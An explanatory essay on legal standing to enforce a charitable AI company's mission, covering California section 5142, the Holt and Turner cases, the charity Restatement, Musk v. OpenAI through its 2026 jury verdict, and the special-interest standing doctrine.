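# Who besides the state may sue to enforce an AI company's mission: legal scholars' arguments for and against wider standing

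## Why the state enforces a charity's mission, and which private parties may already sue

Several American AI developers have written a duty to benefit humanity into their legal documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so through the nonprofit corporation that controls it, a charity now called the OpenAI Foundation. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, critics of the company quote the charity's purpose from its articles of incorporation: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation, or PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. This form gives some shareholders a right to sue.

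A member of the public could not sue the OpenAI Foundation solely because it had drifted from its purpose, even though that purpose is meant to benefit the public. A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, which judges decide separately from whether the claim is correct. A court can therefore dismiss a suit at the start even if the plaintiff is right about the charity's wrongdoing. In American charity law, the right to sue usually belongs to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and sues on the public's behalf when someone misuses their assets.

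### The case for leaving it to the attorney general

The oldest reason for the state to enforce a charity's mission is that a charity has nobody else to watch it. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest trustee, and a company has shareholders. A charitable trust, meaning property that must be used for a charitable purpose, serves an indefinite public instead. California courts also use the term "charitable trust" for the assets of a nonprofit corporation. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces state enforcement to early English common law, under which the king's lawyers defended subjects who could not defend themselves. Judges extended that role to charities. The attorney general now has that role and can investigate a charity and ask a court to act, but cannot run the charity or overrule its directors on matters within their discretion.

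The other reasons concern what would happen if anyone could sue. In the Supreme Court of California's *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a case about an ousted charity director, the justices acknowledged the traditional worry that people with no stake in a charity would harass it with suits. For a charity whose beneficiary is humanity the worry is easy to picture. There would be no natural limit on the number of plaintiffs or on their theories of what benefits humanity, and the charity would defend each case with money meant for the mission. (State enforcement can cost the charity money too. Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 12598*, when a court awards the attorney general legal fees, it divides the bill between the charity and the individual defendants as it finds fair.)

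Courts have therefore let few private parties sue. According to the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, most states follow an older rule that allows suits by the attorney general or another public officer, by a co-trustee, and by a person with a "special interest" in the trust. A special interest is a stake distinct enough from the general public's. The judges in *Kania v. Chatham*, a North Carolina case, expected few people to have one because charitable beneficiaries are so indefinite.

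Critics of this arrangement usually say that attorneys general lack the staff and money to oversee charities, and attorneys general say so themselves. In a brief for the *Turner* case, the California Attorney General (2022) counted more than 100,000 registered charities with over $854 billion in assets, and told the court that his office could not reasonably investigate every allegation alone. The lower court in the same case had also said that an elected official may hesitate, for political reasons, to investigate respectable trustees.

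The argument that attorneys general lack the resources to oversee charities is weaker for OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both examined its restructuring, and the Delaware review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Few charities get that much attention. The harder case is when an attorney general has looked and sees nothing worth suing over, but someone better informed disagrees.

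In the Supreme Court of California case *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), three of 26 trustees sued the other 23 over the majority's decision to turn the college into a conventional medical school. The college had raised money since 1914 to teach osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes the musculoskeletal system and manual treatment. The attorney general concluded that the plan would not harm the public interest and declined to act, and he argued that nobody else could sue.

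The court disagreed with him on both points. It found that he had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would benefit the public. Applied to OpenAI, this means that an official who thinks a change is good for California must still determine whether it serves the mission. The court also let the three trustees sue. It reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of wrongdoing, or may be too busy to act unless the public harm is serious, whereas trustees see it at first hand. The concern about harassment did not apply to trustees, since they are few and already have a duty to manage the charity. Justice McComb dissented, writing that the statute gave the task to the attorney general and mentioned nobody else, and that legislators had left a 1954 decision to that effect unchanged for ten years.

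*Holt* did not decide that the college had broken its trust, only that the minority could try to prove it.

### Who may sue under section 5142

California legislators sided with the majority in 1978, when they enacted the state's first self-contained nonprofit corporation law. Corporations Code section 5142 lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust.

The corporation itself may sue, or a member may sue in its name. The corporation is unlikely to sue when the people accused of the breach control it. A member's suit is a derivative suit, which an insider brings on the organisation's behalf, usually against its directors. The member must have belonged to the organisation at the time of the disputed transaction, and must either have asked the board to act first or explain why they didn't. Many charities have no members in this legal sense.

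Officers and directors can sue over any breach of the charitable trust without the state's permission. For a charity like OpenAI's, which has a small board and no shareholders of its own, they are the most plausible private enforcers the statute allows.

Anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets may also sue. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if some condition fails, as when a family gives land to a school on terms that return it if the school closes. A contractual interest would come from an agreement attached to the assets. The list does not include donors as such, so a donor has to show that the gift came with one of these interests.

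The last parties who may sue are the attorney general and anyone the attorney general grants relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name and under its supervision. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, asked for this status but did not get it. An applicant files a draft complaint, and the proposed defendant has 15 days to object. A successful applicant posts a $500 undertaking and provides sureties for all the costs of the case. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the suit or dismiss it at any stage. It is unclear whether a relator who wins can recover legal fees. Relator status is therefore useful only when the attorney general agrees with a complaint but lacks the staff to pursue it.

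The list does not include employees below the rank of officer, beneficiaries, or the general public. Anyone who sues under the first four entries must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

Even when a plaintiff wins, a court can cancel or block a contract under section 5142 only if every party to the contract is also a party to the suit, none of them paid in good faith without knowing of the charitable restriction, and the result is fair. If a company has large investors and long supply agreements, a court may be able to undo little in a suit filed after those deals have closed.

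### A director who loses her seat

Relying on directors to sue is risky because other directors can remove them. Debra Turner sat on the five-member board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity named for her late partner. After his death, the trust that was to fund the foundation settled a claim by his disinherited son at a total cost of $15 million. Turner was the only director who opposed a settlement. In May 2017 she sued the other four for breach of charitable trust and self-dealing. That November they nominated and re-elected one another, but nobody nominated her, and the trial court dismissed her claims because she was no longer a director.

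In 2021 the Court of Appeal agreed, borrowing the company-law rule that a shareholder who sells her shares partway through a derivative suit loses the right to continue it. The Supreme Court of California reversed without dissent, partly because the shareholder statute covers suits "instituted or maintained", while the charity statutes require only that a director "bring" one. Its main reason was that the lower court's rule would let accused directors end a case by not re-electing the director who sued.

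The defendants compared charity directors with shareholders, but the court answered that a shareholder's only interest is financial and goes with the shares, whereas charity directors are mostly volunteers who care about the cause even after they leave the board. The defendants also pointed out that an ousted director could apply to become a relator. The attorney general opposed relying on that option because he would have to vet and monitor each such suit, and the cost rules discourage applicants anyway. The defendants warned of harassment too, but the court reasoned that few former directors have pending suits, that they owed duties to the charity when they filed, and that any money recovered goes to the charity. The court also refused to limit the rule to directors whose colleagues removed them in bad faith, since motives are hard to prove.

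The *Turner* rule still helps only directors who sue before they leave the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. If any of them had sued before leaving, they could have continued the suit under the rule.

### Horwitz and the Restatement

Jill Horwitz, then a law professor at UCLA, supported Turner in court. Horwitz and McLaughlin (2022) wrote *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief* with an alliance of California nonprofits, and the justices drew on its account of how charity boards work. The two scholars were the principal drafters of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, published in 2021, the first Restatement on charities. Restatements are the institute's summaries of the law, which courts often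 follow but are not bound by. As Reporter, Horwitz led the drafting and took the text through panels of judges, regulators and practitioners before the institute's members approved it in 2019.

Chapter 6 deals with private plaintiffs. The ALI Adviser lists four kinds of suit there:

1. direct suits against a charity;
2. derivative suits on a charity's behalf;
3. suits to enforce the purposes of charitable assets, or the terms on which a charity administers them;
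4. suits to change those purposes or terms.

Special-interest standing lets a private party sue if a court finds that its stake is distinct enough from the general public's. It is available for derivative suits, suits to enforce and suits to modify, but not for direct suits.

The Restatement gives ousted directors broader standing than the court needed to give them in *Turner*. Under § 6.02, a former board member may start a derivative suit even after leaving, if she lost her seat because she tried to deal with the harm. That would cover some directors whom section 5142 leaves out.

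The rule for outsiders is much stricter. Horwitz and McLaughlin quote part of § 6.05, which requires, among other things, that the attorney general "is not exercising the office's authority" to protect the assets at issue. The clearest example is a state whose attorney general's office has no working charity oversight. Other examples are an attorney general who will not act but does not object to the suit, or one who has a conflict of interest. According to the commentary, however, neither approving a transaction nor settling with the charity is enough to prove a conflict. This makes it harder for an outsider to challenge OpenAI's restructuring, which two attorneys general reviewed and allowed. An exception remains for "extremely rare cases", such as when the attorney general actively supports a breach of trust.

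Horwitz's brief defends the standing of plaintiffs whom the legislature had already authorised to sue. She and McLaughlin accepted that charities need protection from vexatious suits, and said that courts rarely grant special-interest standing.

Horwitz also looks to the state in her writing on OpenAI. In 2024 she published an article on OpenAI's board with Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's centre on philanthropy and nonprofits. Their summary of it, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), argued that coverage of Altman's dismissal had overlooked the charity's central role. They wrote that the charity's safeguards depended on its directors' willingness to fulfil their duties despite strong financial pressure not to. Although they saw that regulators' budgets were depleted, they asked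 that "some government authority remain alert" and did not ask for new private plaintiffs.

### OpenAI's structure and the choice of state

In the structure those three scholars described, the nonprofit controlled a company that acted as general partner of a for-profit partnership. The partnership's investors accepted a cap on their returns and agreed that the charity's purposes would govern the partnership. Another company, OpenAI LLC, sat below the partnership and had Microsoft as a minority owner. Its operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

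OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, and the Foundation appoints the PBC's board (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not objecting. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important one to be the requirement that the PBC's directors weigh only the mission in safety and security decisions.

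Before the deal was final, Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general can police only the nonprofit's board, so the state has no power over the business that the board lacks. The concessions give the state some of that power by agreement. But only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum, so outsiders have no obvious right to enforce it.

The parties could also dispute which state's standing rules apply. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, so a defendant could argue that section 5142, part of a statute for California nonprofits, does not let a director of a Delaware nonprofit sue. A plaintiff could answer that the work and many of the assets are in California, whose attorney general has already used his powers over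 the company. The choice of state may matter less for deciding what the assets can be used for, because Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz read Delaware case law as restricting a charity's general assets to that charity's own purposes, which is close to the rule in *Holt*.

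## A donor as enforcer: Musk v. OpenAI

Section 5142 does not list donors among those who may sue, so Elon Musk had to argue that he fit one of its listed categories. He founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave about $38 million to support it between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in February 2018. He already owned a competitor, xAI, when he sued in federal court in Oakland in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned the charity he had funded into a business that enriched them.

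Musk had to rely on his position as a donor because he had no easier route. *Turner* did not help him, since he had been off the board for six years when he filed. He and Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, also tried to sue on the charity's behalf over self-dealing, under a neighbouring statute that allows members to do so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim because neither of them was still a member. According to OpenAI (2026), three derivative claims failed because Musk had no standing to seek remedies for the nonprofit.

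### The March 2025 order

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's planned conversion until a trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had to show that he was likely to win, and she called that "a toss-up" because it was unclear whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. His evidence was mostly emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But there was no gift agreement, and some evidence suggested that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit.

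Because it was unclear whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, it was also unclear whether he had standing to sue. Settlor standing is the right of a trust's creator, called the settlor, to sue to enforce its terms. Musk would have had that right if his gifts had created a trust. If they were ordinary donations, he had no trust to enforce and, as Fortune (2025) explained, no standing to challenge the conversion. Courts usually try to settle standing before they consider the merits, but here both depended on the same emails.

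In a footnote to the order, Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk as a settlor for the purpose of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, "given the modern trend in that direction"; she did not rule that his standing was a toss-up. She also offered him an early trial, and wrote that if a trust did exist, fairness would favour the plaintiffs, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

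Rose Chan Loui thought the judge was wrong to look for a charitable trust in the emails. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a podcast episode recorded two days after the order, she pointed out that OpenAI is a corporation whose assets California law treats as held in charitable trust. OpenAI's commitment to the public made those assets charitable, regardless of what Musk expected when he gave. In her view, the emails matter only for deciding whether Musk is the right plaintiff. If he isn't, OpenAI still owes the public the same duty, and the attorney general can still enforce it. Her reading fits the rule in *Holt*.

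### The attorney general stays out

With relator status, Musk would not have needed the argument about trusts. He and Zilis had applied for it, and when they got no answer they named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant. In April 2025 Bonta declined to join the suit, and in June he refused to reconsider. His office did not see how the suit served the public interest.

Musk had just tried to buy the property in dispute, which made it difficult for an attorney general to let him sue in the state's name. In February 2025, he offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the bid undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

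### OpenAI's four arguments on standing

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling a judge can grant without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. The company made four arguments about standing.

OpenAI first argued that Musk had legally given it nothing, because his money had passed through other organizations. His early gifts went through YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations for a project still waiting for tax-exempt status. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction at once and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise on where it goes. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue his fund over its fees.

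OpenAI also denied that California recognises settlor standing. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, which the *Holt* court followed, expressly barred settlors from suing. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts lets them sue, but OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Even under the newer text, a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. OpenAI argued that the only restrictions Musk could name were promises it had already made to everybody in its certificate and charter.

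Chan Loui had made much the same argument against the judge's reasoning: if the duty comes from OpenAI's public commitments, it covers all the charity's assets, and no donor has a special claim to enforce it.

OpenAI's third argument was that even a direct donor would have lacked standing. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and it read section 5142 as covering only charities incorporated in California. Musk had disclaimed any right to get his money back and had dropped his contract claim a week earlier, so he had neither a reversionary nor a contractual interest. The best California precedent for donors was *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a state appeals court let a foundation proceed with a suit over a professorship in heart and chest surgery it had endowed at UCLA. The gift's terms sent the money to another University of California medical school if UCLA broke the conditions,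 and OpenAI argued that the foundation had standing because of this transfer clause.

Musk's noncash gifts were the last item. He had given Teslas for four employees he named, and those four received them. OpenAI argued that nobody could hold his time, advice and reputation in trust because they were not property.

### The January 2026 ruling

In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's challenge to Musk's standing. She noted that the *Holt* court had described donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes as having an interest in the trust, though that remark was not needed to decide the case. She disagreed with OpenAI's reading of *L.B. Research*. The donor in that case had no reversionary interest either, because the money would have gone to another medical school rather than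 back to the donor. She also saw no need for California courts to adopt the Third Restatement phrase by phrase, since they had consulted it in other trust disputes.

She distinguished *Pinkert* because that donor was suing his own fund over fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received the money over how it used it. Nobody had identified any instance in which an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's gifts. She wrote that denying standing to people who give through intermediaries would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

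Gonzalez Rogers also held that California's section 5142 applied to OpenAI despite its Delaware incorporation, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there, and allegedly committed the breach there. This holding may help a future plaintiff more than her rulings on donors, since a director of the OpenAI Foundation could cite it too.

She left several factual disputes for trial, including when Musk discovered the alleged wrong, whether he had relied on the founders' assurances, and what Microsoft knew. Another was whether he had required, as terms of his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it publish its technology for others to use. Such terms could create a trust even if they matched what the charity already intended to do, just as a donor can give money to a research hospital specifically for medical research.

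Gonzalez Rogers's appeal to a "modern trend" is the part of her ruling most open to challenge. The cases she cited show California judges using the Third Restatement, but OpenAI had pointed out that the main one concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust and did not address settlors. In *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), a California appeals court had said it was well established that a settlor with no reversionary interest lacks standing. Other federal judges in the state had read *L.B. Research* as narrowly as OpenAI did. Her ruling does not bind California's courts, and the state's Supreme Court has not decided the point.

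MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes Musk's fallback argument that OpenAI's requests for donations brought his gifts under California's charitable solicitations statute. OpenAI replied that the statute created no trust here. Musk's theory would have covered many other donors, because many give in response to a request and few negotiate terms.

### The time limits

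Shortly before trial, Musk gave up any remedy for himself (*Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, 2026). He asked the court to return the defendants' gains to the charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring. OpenAI objected that he could not switch remedies so close to trial, and reminded the judge that she had already dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf.

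The trial began on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, but she accepted it at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*.

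The American Bazaar lists a different cut-off date for each claim. Each date is counted back from the day Musk sued the defendant in question. He added Microsoft, which he accused of helping with the breach, three months after the others.

| Claim | Time limit | Date of suit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
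| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

The limitations period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, after Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. In September 2020 Musk made his last payment and wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". A three-year period starting with that remark would have ended in September 2023, eleven months before he sued.

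Musk answered that the change came gradually. He said he did not grasp its extent until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He argued that OpenAI had not told him it had moved nearly all its intellectual property and staff out of the nonprofit. If the limitations period had started in January 2023, both of his claims against OpenAI would have been filed in time.

The attorney general has much longer to sue than a donor does. Government Code section 12596 allows ten years from the time a claim arises, so the state could sue over the 2019 subsidiary until 2029, though its agreement not to oppose the restructuring makes that unlikely. A donor who waits to see whether a charity will correct itself can run out of time to sue while the state still can.

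The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not rule on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which rested on Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict did not change the January ruling on standing.

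Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyer planned to ask permission to appeal without waiting for the remaining claims in the case to be resolved, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected the appeal to be difficult for him. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the change. If he revived the case, OpenAI could ask the appeals court to reconsider his standing as well.

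### Whether donors make good enforcers

A rich donor can pay for an investigation that an attorney general's office might never start. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". They also obtained a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer doubted that OpenAI's big donors had meant to fund a closed, for-profit business. Whatever the outcome, the public has learned more about how OpenAI changed from the lawsuit than from two state reviews.

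Donors also know firsthand what a charity promised them. Musk's closeness to the founders gave him the emails on which his claim rested, but it also hurt his case by giving the jury reason to think he should have anticipated the change. A donor who knew less would have more time to sue but less evidence of the promise.

The Philanthropy Roundtable, a network of American donors, promotes a model bill that would let donors sue when a charity breaks a written restriction on an endowed gift. Such a rule would settle the argument over *L.B. Research* for donors who put their terms in writing. It would have done little for Musk because he had no gift agreement.

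In a 2007 article, *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead*, the nonprofit law scholar Evelyn Brody raised the main objection to donor standing. She worried that it would give donors lasting control over money they had given away. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, told *Fortune* something similar, comparing a donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. The remedies Musk requested lend this worry some support. He asked the court to keep authority over any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that related to OpenAI's founding commitments, which could have left a judge overseeing the company's ordinary business for years.

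Musk's motives are a separate problem. OpenAI called the suit harassment, and Altman described it as an attempt to slow down a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). A bad motive does not make a claim false, and Musk asked for the money to go to the charity. But xAI stood to gain from any order that broke up OpenAI's business, even if Musk received no damages. A court could limit this danger by controlling the remedy, for example by refusing to unwind a deal when a narrower order would protect the charity.

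The gap between what a donor wanted and what the public needs is harder to fix. Musk wanted OpenAI to publish its technology. In its original certificate, OpenAI promised open source only "when applicable", and publishing a powerful model can conflict with safety because nobody can recall it afterwards. Other donors gave most of the roughly $133 million that OpenAI received between 2016 and 2020, and they may have had different hopes for it. A donor who sues asks a court to enforce the terms of one gift, which may differ from what would most benefit humanity.

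## A party with a special interest: Rose Chan Loui's suggestion for OpenAI

In March 2025, when it was unclear whether Musk could sue, Rose Chan Loui suggested in her 80,000 Hours interview that Judge Gonzalez Rogers could let a "special interest party" argue for the public if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not act. She had in mind something like a foundation concerned with the safe development of AI, which would bring its own money to the litigation. Musk could stay in the case, but the foundation would lead the argument for the charity.

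Chan Loui gave four conditions:

1. the attorney general is not exercising the office's authority, for example because it lacks money or staff;
2. the charitable assets would otherwise go unprotected;
3. the alleged misconduct is serious or egregious;
4. the relief sought is appropriate to enforce the charity's purposes.

Chan Loui thought OpenAI's situation could meet the requirements for special-interest standing, but warned that courts do not grant it very often. She also thought an objection from the attorney general might block it, unless the judge believed the attorney general was staying out of the case for political reasons.

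Chan Loui said that "the court appoints" the party, which overstates the judge's role. In the cases below, plaintiffs filed a suit or asked to join one, and a judge then decided whether their stake was distinct enough. A safety foundation would likewise have had to apply and then defend its right to take part.

### How courts decide who has a special interest

The phrase comes from section 391 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts (1959), which sets out the older rule that most states follow. Its commentary, which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals discussed in *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), gives narrow examples. If a trust exists for the poor members of one church, any of them can sue on behalf of the group, but someone who is only a possible beneficiary usually cannot.

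California's courts adopted this approach in *Holt*. The Third Restatement keeps the special-interest category and describes it as a compromise between sparing charities needless suits and making up for the limits of attorneys general. The California Court of Appeal quoted the Restatement in *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc* (2022).

In 1993 three scholars, Blasko, Crossley and Lloyd, identified four factors that courts consider. As Morrison, in *Enforcing the Duties of Nonprofit Fiduciaries* (2015), sets them out, they are:

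- how extraordinary the challenged act and the requested remedy are;
- whether the charity or its directors committed fraud or misconduct;
- whether the attorney general is available and effective;
- who the charity benefits, and how those people are related to it.

One factor may be enough for standing, and a court weighs the factors when they conflict. Chan Loui's conditions are similar to the first three, but none corresponds to the fourth, the plaintiff's connection to the charity. Most special-interest plaintiffs have lost on that factor.

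The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006) shows how much the fourth factor can matter. The Milton Hershey School served orphaned children and had a trust worth more than $5 billion. Its alumni association believed the trust was diverting money from those children and took its concerns to the attorney general. He investigated, partly at the association's expense, and in 2002 reached an agreement with the school and its trustee. A year later all three parties essentially rescinded it, and the association sued to restore the 2002 terms.

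A lower court applied a version of the scholars' test and voted four to three to let the association sue. It cited the size of the trust, the association's 70-year relationship with the school, and its role in exposing the problem. The state's Supreme Court reversed, requiring a substantial, direct and immediate interest instead of weighing the test's factors. The justices found that the association would gain or lose nothing from the case, and that "intensity of concern" was no substitute for such an interest. They added that the association could still urge the attorney general to act.

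A safety foundation would be in a weaker position than the alumni. It would not share a founder with OpenAI, have offices on its property or have worked for decades with the people it serves.

### Refusals and successes

CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of an open textbook, reprints the opinion in *Russell v. Yale University*. Yale planned to reorganize its divinity school and demolish large parts of the quadrangle that John Sterling's trust had paid for. An heir of Sterling, some alumni donors and some students sued, arguing that people with a special interest may sue when the attorney general does not. The Connecticut court accepted that the plaintiffs were sincere but held that none of them had standing. Sterling could not have enforced the gift, so his heir couldn't either. The alumni had made unrestricted gifts, and the students had not alleged any injury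 to themselves.

In a Georgia case in the same chapter, two faculty members who had donated to an endowed accounting chair claimed that a university official had appointed an unqualified friend to it. They said that the attorney general had a conflict of interest because he also represented the university's governing board. The court said that a conflict would justify bringing in a district attorney or a special assistant attorney general, but would not give standing to people without a special interest. An absent or conflicted attorney general is therefore not always enough to give others standing, although Chan Loui's first condition centers on that situation.

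The *Narcotics Anonymous* case is the most relevant to California. A group calling itself a region of the fellowship sued the corporation that holds the fellowship's literature in trust. The court refused to let the group sue, mainly because the trust was revocable. The people who had set it up could end it at any time, so they could supervise it without a court's help. OpenAI's charity has no founder with that power, so this reasoning would not bar a suit by a safety foundation. But the court also noted that the group had not shown it belonged to a class "few in number", a phrase from *Holt*. Narcotics Anonymous has hundreds of thousands of members, and the judges did not want to let every subset of them sue.

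The plaintiffs in *Hooker v. Edes Home* belonged to a much smaller class. Margaret Edes left money in 1905 to provide a free home for poor, elderly widows in Georgetown, a neighbourhood of Washington. In the 1980s the trustees decided to sell the house and move its functions to a nursing facility. Four women who hoped to live there sued. The trial judge dismissed their case because the trustees had discretion to turn any applicant away.

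The appeals court reversed. It held that one of the women, Mary Hooker, a healthy 60-year-old widow with an income of $4,596 a year, could represent the others who qualified. The judges relied on the combination of a sharply defined class, limited in number, and a proposal by the trustees to fundamentally change the institution. A dispute over such a change happens only once, so it doesn't carry the risk of endless litigation that disputes over everyday decisions could. The judges contrasted the case with *Kania*, in which some 930 students had been nominated for a scholarship and each one who lost could have sued.

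A Washington judge, Robert Okun, used similar reasoning in 2014 when the Corcoran Gallery of Art, short of money, proposed to give its collection to the National Gallery and its art college to George Washington University. The advocacy group Save the Corcoran asked to oppose the plan in court. Okun allowed seven current students and two current faculty and staff members to do so but refused the group, according to Zongker (2014), in *Judge*. He also refused alumni and former employees. Greer, a reporter for the university's student newspaper, wrote that Okun found a "special interest" that neither the Corcoran nor the attorney general represented. The attorney general had already endorsed the plan.

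In *Not so Fast*, the art lawyer O'Donnell (2014) called the result sensible. He thought that people who expected to be studying or working at the Corcoran in a few weeks had the clearest injury, and that community organizations had the weakest claim. The nine gained access to seven years of audited accounts and to board minutes, but they did not stop the merger, which Judge Okun approved in August (Washingtonian, *The Corcoran Will Be Dissolved, Judge Rules*, 2014).

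Organizations sometimes win standing. The *Hershey* opinion describes a historical society that could sue a chapel because the same man had founded both and they had shared a building since 1918, and a Catholic diocese that had standing because the trust gave its bishop a role in choosing scholarship recipients. Each was connected to the charity through the charity's own arrangements. A foundation that had funded OpenAI under a written grant agreement might have a similar connection, but it would then be suing as a donor.

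### Whether section 5142 leaves room

These cases mostly concern trusts, or corporations that courts treated like trusts. In *Hooker*, both sides agreed that trust rules decided standing, even though the Edes Home was a corporation. Not every court treats a nonprofit corporation this way. Nonprofit Issues, a newsletter on charity law, reports that a court ruled against Howard University alumni and said the school was not a charitable trust. California avoids this difficulty by treating a nonprofit corporation's assets as held in charitable trust, but the list of plaintiffs in section 5142 presents another.

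That list does not include people with a special interest. Chan Loui went through it earlier in the same interview, while explaining Musk's difficulties, but did not say where the party she suggested would fit. The closest category, people with a legal interest in the assets, would not normally include a safety foundation.

A foundation could argue that section 5142's list of people who may sue is not exhaustive, because the section does not say that nobody else can. In *Holt*, the statute then in force named only the attorney general, but the court still allowed the three trustees to sue. The *Narcotics Anonymous* court also treated special-interest standing as still valid, more than forty years after legislators wrote section 5142.

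The opposing argument seems stronger. Legislators drew up a detailed list 14 years after *Holt* relied on section 391. They could have copied that section's special-interest category, but they wrote a narrower one. Statutes have displaced the doctrine elsewhere. New Hampshire's Supreme Court, for example, held that a law on charitable funds had ended special-interest standing to contest gifts, according to Nonprofit Issues.

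The plaintiffs in *Narcotics Anonymous* cited section 5142 to show that revocable and irrevocable trusts should be treated alike, but they never explained what property or contractual interest they had, so the court treated the argument as forfeited. It did not decide whether someone outside the list could sue a nonprofit corporation. A foundation suing OpenAI would probably have to win that point first.

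### A safety foundation in March 2025

A foundation that took up Chan Loui's suggestion as soon as she made it would have done so while OpenAI still planned to remove the nonprofit from control of the business.

The first condition would have been an immediate problem. Delaware's attorney general had opened her review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, and she had filed a brief in Musk's case. California had asked OpenAI for documents. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) later described an investigation lasting a year and a half, so it was well under way by March. Outsiders could see little of this. Chan Loui said she had heard nothing from Delaware for a while and did not know how far California had got. But a judge could have asked the two offices and learned that both were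 working on it.

The assets might have gone unprotected if both states had dropped their reviews, because only Musk would then have been left to defend them, and his standing was in doubt.

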